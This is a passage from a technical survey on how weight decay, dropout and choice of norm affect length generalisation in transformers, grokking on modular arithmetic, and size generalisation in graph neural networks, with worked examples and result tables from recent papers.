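Guessing would score 10%. The head's attention was sharp at 16 items and spread out as the sets grew, as the theory predicts. However, the network must also distinguish much closer values in larger sets, because the average difference between the two highest priorities falls from about 0.06 with 16 items to about 0.001 with 1,024. The fall in accuracy therefore overstates the effect of dispersion alone.

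The experiment did not include a run without the penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty made dispersion worse. Veličković and colleagues included the penalty because large weights can overfit and give the wrong item the highest score, and a wider gap then does more harm than good. Both the gap and the weight norms grew during training despite the penalty.

The second row of the table shows the effect of their remedy, adaptive temperature. After training, they use entropy to measure how spread out a head's attention is. If the entropy is above 0.5, they lower θ according to a fitted formula. Halving θ has the same effect on the shares as doubling every score, but leaves the weights unchanged. Setting θ to zero would put all attention on the item with the highest score, which is harmful when that is the wrong item.

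The gains in this task were small but statistically significant for 64 or more items. Gemma 2B also improved on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when fine-tuned with adaptive temperature. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and write that their theorem still applies to it.

Multiplying all scores by ln n, a method that David Chiang and Peter Cholak proposed in 2022, changes the result more fundamentally. The share of the highest-scoring item becomes

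nᵍ / (nᵍ + n − 1),

which approaches 1 for any gap g above 1 and zero for any gap below 1. A gap of 1.77 gives a share of 90% at 16 items and 99.5% at 1,024. In this simple case, any share above about 52% at 16 items implies a gap above 1. A penalty that leaves attention reasonably sharp in training then does no harm at greater lengths.

### Weight decay and dropout in language models

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested the effect of weight decay on much larger networks. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text, in sequences of 2,000 tokens (2K). They compared weight decay of 0.1, dropout without weight decay, and no regularisation, with three random seeds for each setting.

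The models were tested on RULER, a set of long-context tasks that includes finding a passkey hidden in a long text. In the best run with weight decay, performance on inputs longer than 2K peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. In the best run without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, then fell by almost half before training ended at about 80,000 steps. Leaving out weight decay delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and on average, performance in the runs without weight decay declined more than in the best one.

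Dropout worked much better, but only when they moved it. Transformers usually apply dropout to a layer's output, before the next normalisation. Dropout with probability p sets some values to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which preserves the average but makes the values vary more. The normalisation then divides by a larger number than it does when the finished model runs without dropout. As a result, the average signal in training is too small by a factor of about

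1/√(1 + κp/(1 − p)),

where κ is the mean square of the layer's output divided by that of the whole signal entering the normalisation. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.91. Applying dropout after the normalisation removes this mismatch in the average. Vasylenko and colleagues also propose variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which rescales and shifts the values so that their variance matches as well.

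After 44,000 steps, the best VPAD run had a RULER score 60% higher than the best run without regularisation, and its score declined much less afterwards. Dropout in the usual position did worse than no regularisation on the passkey task and on predicting long texts. The same mismatch may explain an earlier result on integer addition, where a dropout rate of 0.2 severely impaired length generalisation. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch, but they did not repeat the experiment.

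They also restricted some attention layers of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, to a window of 4K tokens, then continued its training on 1 billion tokens in sequences of 4K. The dropout runs in the table used p = 0.3.

| Further training | Passkey, 8K | Passkey, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No regularisation | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
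| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

Dropout greatly improved results on longer inputs but made them somewhat worse at the training length. Weight decay made no difference, but this run could hardly have shown an effect, because with a learning rate of 0.00002 and about 1,000 steps, decay of strength 0.1 shrinks the weights by only about 0.2% in total. In the runs from scratch, decay alone would have shrunk the weights more than fiftyfold, but the gradient updates counteracted it.

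### Why weight decay might hurt

Vasylenko and colleagues did not test why weight decay made length generalisation worse. Dispersion may explain it, since decay shrinks the query and key weights, which limits the gap between attention scores. Several of their results suggest that dispersion is not the whole explanation.

The models with weight decay collapsed at twice the training length, as the next table shows. Diluted attention does not easily explain such a sudden failure. If the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant items stays fixed, doubling the number of items lowers a 90% share of attention only to about 82%. Small losses of attention could add up over 24 layers, but nobody has shown that they do so here. The table also includes ASEntmax, a sparse alternative to softmax that can give irrelevant items a share of exactly zero.

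| Attention | Regularisation | RULER, 2K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Weight decay | 40.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Softmax | VPAD | 44.2 | 34.8 | 12.3 |
| ASEntmax | Weight decay | 44.0 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| ASEntmax | VPAD | 48.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 |

Replacing softmax helped considerably even with weight decay, so the form of attention matters. But VPAD helped more, and also improved the sparse models. In a separate test on SmolLM3, scaling the attention scores with input length raised a VPAD model's result at 128K from 66.1 to 74.1. Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that dropout and attention scaling address different problems, and that overfitting to the training length is distinct from the problems of softmax.

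Weight decay also appeared to hurt Mamba2, a recurrent model. On the passkey task at twice the training length, Mamba2 averaged 30.5 with weight decay, 50.6 without it and 76.4 with VPAD. Mamba2 has no softmax attention, so dispersion cannot explain any difference. However, the harm from weight decay is uncertain because the scores varied widely between the three seeds, with standard deviations of 16 to 31 points.

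Another possible explanation is that weight decay speeds up training. In networks with normalisation layers, it keeps the effective learning rate high, and in these experiments longer training made length generalisation worse. Weight decay may therefore cause the same decline earlier. Matching the effective learning rates of the two runs would test this, but Vasylenko and colleagues did not do so.

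### How precisely the weights must be set

A norm measures how large a solution's weights are, but not how much they can change before the solution fails. Zhu and Chiang (2026) study this second property in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*. They limit every parameter to the range from −B to B and define the exact-solution volume as the fraction of possible settings that are correct on every input of length n. This equals the probability that a setting drawn uniformly at random is correct.

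They calculated the volume for four tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, using transformers with one layer, one head and attention scores multiplied by ln n. They then trained the models on lengths up to 51 and tested them on lengths up to 511, where guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Task | Volume shrinks like | Accuracy at about ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | constant | 100% |
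| Report whether most symbols are 1 | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Report the symbol at a given position | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Report whether the number of 1s is odd | zero for large n | not trained |

The position task shows where the required precision comes from. To read position k, the head can give position j the score −(j − k)², which is highest at j = k. Expanding the square gives 2jk − j² − k², and the last term is the same for every j. It is therefore enough for the keys to contain j and j² and for the query to contain k and a constant. With arbitrary weights, the score at position k + Δ minus the score at k is

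Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ),

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are fixed combinations of the weights. The head works if this difference is negative for every position other than k. In the ideal solution, δ is negative and the other three are zero.

A small error in χ can leave the head correct on training inputs but make it fail on longer ones. Suppose δ = −1, ℓ = φ = 0 and χ = 0.0001. At k = 51, the next position scores 0.47 lower than the correct one, so the head reads the right symbol. From k = 71 onwards, the next position scores higher, so the head reads the wrong symbol. To work at every position up to n, the head needs χ within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n. Together, these bounds give the volume of 1/n³.

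Shrinking the weights does not correct this error. Multiplying all query and key weights by the same number multiplies χ, ℓ, φ and δ by a common factor, so the head still fails from position 71.

Zhu and Chiang changed the architecture instead. Where the part of the query that depends on k multiplies j², they passed that part through a function whose output always has length below 1. The error no longer grows with k², and the volume shrinks only like 1/n. Accuracy at length 511, averaged over 20 seeds, rose from 60% to about 85%. The two versions had the same number of parameters, starting weights and training data, so this is good evidence that the change caused the improvement.

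Results from trained models were also consistent with the analysis. Among 100 models of the original design, those with smaller χ and ℓ relative to their training length tended to do better on longer inputs. The rank correlations were −0.66 for χ and −0.52 for ℓ.

Volume does not always predict accuracy, because gradient descent does not draw weights uniformly at random. Adding sinusoidal position information to the majority task made the volume shrink faster, by a further factor of n², yet accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.5%. The calculations also leave out normalisation, residual connections and further layers. Like the weighted penalty in edge counting, the modified architecture suits a task whose structure Zhu and Chiang already knew.

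### What the theoretical guarantees assume

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that a transformer will generalise to every length once its training sequences are long enough. These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the learner, and none of the papers analyses gradient descent.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, compare a network that computes the correct rule with one that a learner has found. Both must belong to a class of networks in which position information either is periodic or concerns only nearby tokens. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on every input up to some length N, they differ by at most a constant times ε on all longer inputs. Xinting Huang and colleagues had already shown that such an N exists, but not how large it is.

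The proof shows that for every long input there is a short one on which each of the two networks produces almost the same output as it does on the long one. For example, if a head averages over all tokens, its output depends only on the proportions of the different tokens, and a short string can approximate the proportions in a long one. The more sensitive the network's output is to these proportions, the longer the short string must be.

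For networks with one layer, part of the required training length N grows with the square of L, a quantity that combines the norms of the embeddings, value weights and later weights in both networks, so small weights help. In an experiment, rules that needed a larger L also needed longer training sequences for the same accuracy. But the bound also contains the term 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest nonzero difference between attention scores. With p = 8, this term is 256 for γ = 1 and 65,536 for γ = 0.5. Shrinking all the weights lowers both L and γ, so an L2 penalty can improve one part of the bound while worsening another. Izzo and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on γ is real or only an artefact of their proof.

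With two layers, the required training length N can grow exponentially with the norms of the first layer's weights, including its query and key weights. A penalty that finds a small-norm solution can reduce N, but only if the correct rule also has a small norm, because the bound depends on both the learned network and the one that implements the correct rule.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give the learner even more favourable conditions. It sees the correct label for every string up to length N, knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program, and can compare all programs within that limit. The programs are written in C-RASP, a simple counting language closely related to transformers. Yang et al. prove that, for programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can use the size limit to compute an N large enough to guarantee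 generalisation to longer strings.

The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a program that accepts exactly the strings that encode its solutions. This program differs from one that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution, and only on inputs at least as long as the shortest encoded solution. A computable N would let an algorithm decide whether any given equation has a solution, which is known to be impossible. The result also applies to a learner that chooses the shortest program that fits, so minimum description length does not avoid it.

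This does not contradict Izzo and colleagues' bound for two layers, which covers a modified architecture, depends on norms and margins, and requires only approximate agreement. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues prove that a length exponential in the program's size is always enough and sometimes necessary.

In practice, a learner sees only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study two such learners for fixed-precision transformers without position information. One may return any network that fits the sample. The other draws random parameters until the network fits, so it favours functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, regardless of the parameters' norm.

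Both guarantees use a threshold length C, which depends on the network's size and precision and on the number of symbols s. As two networks read a string, one can track whether they have disagreed by moving through a series of stages. The process makes at most C moves and never returns to a stage it has left, and each random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next move. Strings shorter than C may never reach the stage where the networks differ, so the theorem gives no assurance for them, however many there are.

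Just above the threshold, lengthening the strings helps far more than adding new ones. With two symbols and C = 20, the chance of at least 20 moves is about one in a million for strings of length 20 and 56% for strings of length 40, so doubling the length cuts the number of samples the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000. Henry and colleagues also prove that the error does depend on length in this way for some rules and input distributions. But for a network the size of a current language model, their formulas for C give lengths far beyond any real text.

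## When weight decay does lead to the generalising solution

Weight decay succeeds most clearly on tasks where the test inputs are no larger than the training inputs. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets held-out ones right. Most experiments use modular addition, where the correct output is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the p² possible pairs (12,769 in this example). In this section, a solution to such a task generalises if it is also correct on the remaining pairs.

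In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in small transformers. In one run, they trained a transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all pairs as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out pairs barely rose before step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps.

That run used no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it. But decay helped more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried. On composing permutations of five objects, it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found a stronger dependence. Its networks did not grok modular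 arithmetic without decay or another regulariser, and they took much longer with weaker decay.

### Why a general rule can need smaller weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network that each produce an answer. One circuit memorises the training pairs. The other computes modular addition with angles. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of ωa, where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and does the same for b. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), and full turns of the circle drop out just as multiples of p do in the remainder. The score of each possible answer c is

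Σ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over a few values of k. Every term equals 1 for the correct answer. With p = 113 and k = 1 alone, the next number up scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. With k = 1, 10 and 40, the correct answer scores 3 and the next number up scores 1.24.

The general circuit uses the same few angles for every pair, so it does not need larger weights when the training set grows, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each new pair. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The weight norm needed for a given score rose with the number of training pairs in these networks, but not in networks that relied almost entirely on the angles.

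Even after the network gets every training answer right, raising the correct answers' scores lowers the training loss, while shrinking the weights lowers the weight decay penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. On training pairs, the general and memorising circuits both add to the correct answer's score. If the general circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit can keep the scores the same while lowering the penalty.

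The memorising circuit forms first because the network learns it faster than the generalising one. In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm was at its highest. The test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the later part of this process in individual hidden units. Each unit already has one dominant frequency, and weight decay removes what remains of the other frequencies, which makes the test loss drop sharply.

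### When memorising is cheaper

This account requires the general circuit to need a smaller weight norm than the memorising circuit to produce the same outputs. Varma and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables. The general table is correct on every pair, but the memorising table is correct only on training pairs and wrong on test pairs. Gradient descent adjusts only the strengths of the two tables, g and m.

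On a training pair, the correct answer scores g + m, so the training loss depends only on the sum. On a test pair, the correct answer scores g and a wrong one scores m, so the model is right only if g is larger than m. The weight penalty decides how the sum divides. Let P_G and P_M be the norms of the two tables at strength 1. In the simulation, the norm grows as the strength to the power 1/1.2. If the squared norms add up, the penalty for a given sum is lowest when

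g/m = (P_M/P_G)³.

| Norm of general table | Norm of memorising table | Cheapest ratio g : m | Test loss in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 : 1 | falls late |
| 4 | 2 | 1 : 8 | never falls |

The strength of the penalty does not appear in the ratio, so stronger decay cannot make the network generalise in the second case. Learning speed affects only how long generalisation is delayed. When Varma and colleagues made the simulation learn both tables equally fast, and the general table needed a smaller weight norm for the same output, the test loss fell from the start.

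The same reversal occurs in real networks. If the training set is small enough, memorising it should require smaller weights than the general rule does, so a network that has already learned the rule should lose it. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at around 70% accuracy on the other pairs. Final accuracy was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

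This is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account, because these networks started from the correct rule and weight decay moved them away from it. The account also explains why decay helps here but not in some earlier examples. With too few examples of parity, a wrong fit has a smaller norm than any accurate one, and the hand-built LSTM counter had much larger weights than a trained network that fitted the same strings.

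The account is less complete for training without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent then similarly favours the efficient circuit, but more slowly. They also found that efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, so the boundary falls at different training set sizes for different networks.

Some rules may have no low-norm circuit that training can find. Power and colleagues' transformers never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their limit on training steps, even when trained on 95% of the pairs.

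### Held-out pairs from the same table

A network that groks modular addition learns to fill in missing entries of a fixed table, which is different from size generalisation. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku puzzle. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, without its digits, so it cannot process a number that is not in the table. The angles it learns also depend on p, so weight decay does not help a network that has learned the angles for p = 113 to add modulo 127.

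The held-out pairs are also the same kind of input as the training pairs. Because the split is random, each number normally appears in many training pairs, and only the combination is new. Suppose instead that the training set left out every pair containing the number 5. The network's input vector for 5 would then receive no gradient from the training loss, and weight decay would shrink it towards zero. After long training, the network would have almost no information that the input was 5. As with the frozen inputs described earlier, the penalty would set what the data left undetermined to a default unrelated to addition.

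### How the norm affects the delay

If decay moves a network slowly from one solution to another, stronger decay and larger steps should both shorten the delay before it generalises. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) predict a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. They confirmed this scaling on modular addition, using 7,560 combinations of η and λ in a network with one hidden layer, and again in a small transformer. When decay was too strong, the networks failed to generalise or even to fit the training data.

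Their theory also explains why the network keeps learning after its training answers are all right. With squared error, decay leaves the outputs slightly too small. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the missing share of each component of the target is about

2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where Λ measures how easily the network can change that component, and λ is suitably scaled. For λ = 0.01, the missing share is 2% at Λ = 1 but 50% at Λ = 0.02. The components that the network represents badly therefore keep the largest relative errors, and these errors drive further learning. The theory assumes that correcting a component also makes it easier to change, which fits the experiments but does not follow from the network's form. Pracher and colleagues also note that the 1/(ηλ) timing occurs in linear models with fixed features, so the timing alone does not confirm their explanation.

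Researchers disagree about whether a small norm itself causes grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute delayed generalisation to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with the weight norm. As the norm grows, the training loss falls and stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises. A network with a large norm can therefore fit the training data long before weight decay brings it to a norm where it generalises. However, other researchers have observed grokking while the norm increased.

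Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. In runs where the weight norm could change freely, their networks generalised on addition modulo 59 when the norm had fallen to about 55. In other runs, they held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step.

| Norm held at | Median steps until 90% test accuracy |
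|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so grokking does not require the norm to fall to a particular value. A larger norm only slows grokking. With the norm fixed, weight decay has almost no effect, because rescaling the weights undoes the uniform shrinkage. The training loss can still fall if the network shifts its fixed norm to the circuit that produces higher scores, so the result is compatible with the efficiency account.

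A smaller norm was not always better. On addition modulo 31, networks whose norm was held 15% below the level at which they normally generalise failed to generalise within the time allowed. Truong and colleagues also found much weaker effects in a transformer with normalisation layers, where the size of many weights does not affect the function the network computes.

The learning rule can also prevent weight decay from leading to the generalising solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several rules on modular addition. Ordinary gradients led to grokking with the optimisers tested. Two other rules were feedback alignment, which passes errors back through fixed random weights, and updates that use only the sign of each gradient. Networks trained with either rule fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The paper's explanation is that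 decay normally removes weight in directions that do not affect the training outputs, while these rules can keep weight there.

### Penalties on sparsity and rank

The generalising solution can be small in one norm and large in another. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, show that a small penalty on any suitable property of the generalising solution can produce grokking. They prove that when the penalty is weak, the network first fits the data close to its starting point. Regularisation then moves it towards the fit with the smallest penalty over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

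The two-weight example, where the output for the input (1, 2) must be 1, shows both phases. Suppose gradient descent starts at zero with step size 0.1 and an L1 penalty of strength 0.00001. After 14 steps, the training output is within 0.0001 of the correct value and the weights are close to (0.2, 0.4), the minimum-L2 solution. The penalty then lowers w₁ by 0.0000004 per step and raises w₂ by half that amount, which keeps the training output almost constant. After another 500,000 steps, the weights reach (0, 0.5).

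If the correct rule is "output half the second number", this is grokking, because the output on (1, 0) falls from 0.2 to the correct value of 0 long after the model has fitted its data. If the rule is "output the first number", the correct output is 1, so the same change increases the error. In both cases, the squared L2 norm rises from 0.2 to 0.25 during the second phase.

Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 weights, of which only 5 were non-zero in the correct solution, and 30 training examples. With an L1 penalty, the training error fell quickly and the error in the weights fell much later. An L2 penalty cannot produce this later fall, because the weights it leads to are a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs point in random directions, 30 of them capture on average 30% of the squared length of the correct weights, so 70% remains as error however long training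 lasts.

Test error can still drop late in training with the L2 penalty. If the starting weights are large, decay slowly removes what is left of them, and the error falls abruptly, then levels off with the network at the wrong solution. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". A sudden improvement is therefore not enough to show that a network has found the right rule.

The low-rank experiment used a 10×10 matrix of rank two with 70 known entries. A penalty on the nuclear norm removed the unnecessary singular values one by one, smallest first, until the model recovered the missing entries. An L1 penalty on the entries did not produce grokking unless the matrix was extremely sparse.

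Added depth can replace the L1 penalty. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight as a product of two or more trainable factors, gradient descent from small values recovered sparse solutions without any penalty, as in the diagonal networks described earlier. With more than two factors and large starting values, a small L2 penalty on the factors produced grokking, although an L2 penalty fails on the ordinary linear model. It works on the factors because it favours solutions with few non-zero weights. For three factors with product w, the smallest sum of squares is 3|w|^(2/3), so one weight of 8 has a penalty of 12, while eight weights of 1 have a total penalty of 24.

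In networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties all led to grokking. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose even though the network generalised. The L2 norm is therefore an unreliable sign of generalisation when the penalty targets a different quantity.

### How a change of norm can reverse the result

Kur and colleagues prove how much the choice of norm can matter when every candidate solution fits the training data perfectly. Their theorem concerns a linear model with far more weights p than examples n, random Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. The correct solution has k weights equal to 1 or −1, and the rest are zero. L1 minimisation can recover at most about n/q nonzero weights, where q = 2 log(p/n), and k is close to that limit.

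Their norm combines L1 with L∞, the largest absolute weight. It splits the weights into a sum u + v and charges

L1 norm of u + (p/κ) × √(2/(πq)) × L∞ norm of v,

using whichever split is cheapest. A larger κ makes the L∞ part cheaper. There are then two natural ways to fit the data:

- The sparse solution puts the correct weights into u, which costs k.
- The spread-out solution gives most weights in v the same tiny size, with signs that fit the training data. The size needed is about √(πnk/2)/p, so the cost is √(nk/q)/κ. Since n/q is close to k, this is about k/κ.

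The sparse solution has the smaller penalty when κ is below 1, and the spread-out solution does when κ is above 1. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, k is about 72, and these approximations give the following penalties.

| κ | Cost of sparse solution | Cost of spread-out solution | Solution selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 80 | sparse, exactly correct |
| 1.1 | 72 | 66 | spread-out, no better than always predicting zero |

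The spread-out weights are each about 0.0003, and their squares add up to 0.11, compared with 72 for the correct weights. The model therefore outputs almost zero on new inputs. Kur and colleagues prove that as n, p and p/n grow (with log p growing more slowly than n), the error relative to predicting zero approaches 0 for any fixed κ below 1 and approaches 1 for any fixed κ above 1. In simulations, the error also jumped near κ = 1.

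The training fit stays exact on both sides because the objective uses the length of the vector of training errors instead of its square. Using spread-out weights to remove a remaining error of length e lowers the error term by e and raises the penalty by only about e/2, so the objective is always lowest when the data are fitted exactly. With squared error, removing a very small error would lower the error term by less than it raised the penalty.

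The theorem compares the final solutions for different norms, so it does not explain why grokking takes so long. It does show that neither a perfect fit nor a small norm is enough for generalisation. The correct solution must also have a smaller value of the chosen norm than the other fits, and whether it does depends on the structure of the target.

Results on norms between L1 and L2 support this. When the target is sparse enough and the model has many more weights than examples, removing the last of the training error also lowers the test error. The gain is larger for sparser targets and for norms closer to L1. If the correct weights are instead Gaussian, and so not sparse, Kur and colleagues prove that removing the last of the training error raises the test error for L1 and every norm between L1 and L2.

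A matching norm is harder to identify for a transformer. Kur and colleagues trained transformers on multiplication modulo 97 and found larger late gains when they scaled the outputs down, which they expected to strengthen the preference for sparse solutions. They leave open in which representation the target is sparse. For modular addition, the target may be sparse in frequency, since the angle circuit uses only a few of the possible frequencies. Choosing a penalty on those frequencies in advance would require knowing something about the rule, as with the weighted penalty in edge counting.

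## What training graphs and penalties together can guarantee for larger graphs

In this section, a solution generalises if it is also correct on graphs larger than any in training. The held-out sums in modular addition combined numbers that had appeared in training, but a larger graph can contain something new, such as a node with more neighbours than any training node. Two well-chosen training graphs were enough to determine the three-parameter edge counter, but deeper graph networks can produce almost any output for a node whose surroundings did not appear in training. Their outputs on larger graphs depend on both the contents of the training graphs and the choice of penalty.

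### What a node can learn of its surroundings

Each layer of a graph neural network computes a node's new value from its current value and its neighbours' values. After d layers, a node's value can depend on nodes up to d edges away, but it does not capture the full structure of that region. Yehudai and colleagues use d-patterns to describe the information it can contain. A node's 0-pattern is its starting value. Its d-pattern consists of its own (d − 1)-pattern and the number of its neighbours with each (d − 1)-pattern.

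If all nodes start with the same value, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, the number of its neighbours. Its 2-pattern is its degree together with the degrees of its neighbours. Five nodes in a row have three different 2-patterns:

- An end node has one neighbour, of degree 2.
- The node next to it has neighbours of degrees 1 and 2.
- The middle node has two neighbours of degree 2.

A row of a thousand nodes has only the same three patterns. But in a star, the central node's degree grows with the graph, so every larger star contains a new 1-pattern.

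A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, which makes some tasks impossible. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles. If all nodes start with the same value, their patterns agree at every depth, so no such network can distinguish the two graphs or count triangles.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a converse. For any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some network with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs. The first d layers distinguish the patterns, and the last two, which act on each node separately, assign each pattern its chosen output. The output on one pattern therefore does not constrain the output on another.

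### Fitting every small graph and failing on large ones

Edge counting shows how this freedom can cause errors. The correct rule halves the sum of all degrees. Suppose no node in the training graphs has more than three neighbours, and a network replaces each degree k with

k + c × max(0, k − 3).

The second term is zero on every training graph, so the network counts their edges correctly whatever c is. On the complete graph with 10 nodes, every degree is 9 and the error is 30c. With c = 1, the network outputs 75 instead of 45, and increasing c can make the error arbitrarily large.

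Yehudai and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a network with d layers can solve a task that assigns a number to each graph, and every large graph contains at least one d-pattern that no small graph has. Then some network with at most d + 3 layers is exactly right on all the small graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the large ones.

For tasks that label individual nodes, the error depends on how common the unfamiliar patterns are. If a group of patterns covers 1% of the nodes in small graphs and 60% in large ones, there is a network whose error rate is about 1% on small graphs and 60% on large ones.

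The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that their norm is small. In the edge-counting example, we can check the norm with the measure described earlier, which is half the smallest squared weight norm of a one-hidden-layer network that computes a given function. Suppose the network receives the degree as its input, the training data fix its output for degrees 0 to 3, and the penalty leaves out the biases. The measure is then 1 for the correct rule and 2 for the rule with c = 1, so an L2 penalty favours the correct rule.

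However, every c between −1 and 0 also gives a penalty of 1. With c = −1, the output never rises above 3, and the network outputs 15 edges for the complete graph instead of 45. The penalty rules out arbitrarily large errors here, but it is the same for the correct rule and this one. For some other rules, as for the parabola, a wrong fit has a lower penalty than the correct one. If the correct label were the number of pairs of neighbours, k(k − 1)/2, the fit with the lowest penalty would give 15 at degree 9 instead of 36.

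### Random graphs with and without new patterns

Yehudai and colleagues tested which solution training finds. They gave one graph network random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, then trained a second network, twice as wide, to reproduce its outputs. The second network could therefore match the first on graphs of every size with no weight larger than 0.1 in magnitude.

The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was joined with probability p = 0.3. All the networks used weight decay, and their error on new graphs of the same kind was effectively zero. On graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same p, error grew with graph size. A node in a 150-node graph has about 45 neighbours, compared with 12 to 15 in training. The networks generalised much better to larger graphs when p was lowered to keep the average degree constant.

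Another test kept the size at 100 nodes and varied p from 0.05 to 0.5. The error was lowest at p = 0.15, where the average degree is about 15, as in training. This is good evidence that changes in local structure, more than size itself, caused the failures. Networks with more layers did worse, which fits the theory, because deeper patterns divide nodes into more kinds, and more of those kinds are missing from the training graphs. Weight decay did not prevent the failures, but the experiments do not show whether it made them better or worse.

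As a remedy, Yehudai and colleagues also train on the large graphs, without using their labels. For each node, they build a tree of its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, and count the nodes of each type at each level. The network first learns to predict these counts on both small and large graphs, then learns the main task from labelled small graphs.

They tried this on seven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, training on the smaller half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.5%. Ordinary training reached 70.0% when tested on small graphs. Accuracy rose by 8.7 percentage points on one protein dataset but fell by 1.4 points on another, and results varied widely between runs. Training on both tasks at once, instead of one after the other, barely improved accuracy.

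In the synthetic tests, the method improved results but did not solve edge counting or degree prediction. A network can learn from unlabelled graphs which patterns exist in large graphs, but not what the correct outputs are. Adding even one labelled large graph improved the synthetic results significantly.

### Shortest paths

A few small training graphs and a penalty are enough to guarantee the right answer on every graph for one well-known problem, finding the shortest distance from a source node to each other node when the edges have lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this problem by starting with 0 at the source and a large number everywhere else. In each step, for each node, it adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge. It then takes the smallest of these sums as the node's new distance, or keeps the old distance if that is smaller.

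An example graph has a source S and two other nodes, A and B, with edges of length 2 from S to A, 3 from A to B, and 7 from S to B.

| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the second step, the route through A gives B a distance of 2 + 3 = 5, which replaces the direct distance of 7. After K steps, the algorithm has found the shortest routes with at most K edges.

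Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied graph networks that also take a minimum over neighbours. Their smallest example has five parameters. For each neighbour, it computes

ReLU(a × distance + c × edge length + b₁).

It then takes the smallest result, multiplies it by w, adds b₂ and applies another ReLU. This is exactly one step of Bellman–Ford if both biases are zero, the weights are positive and wa = wc = 1.

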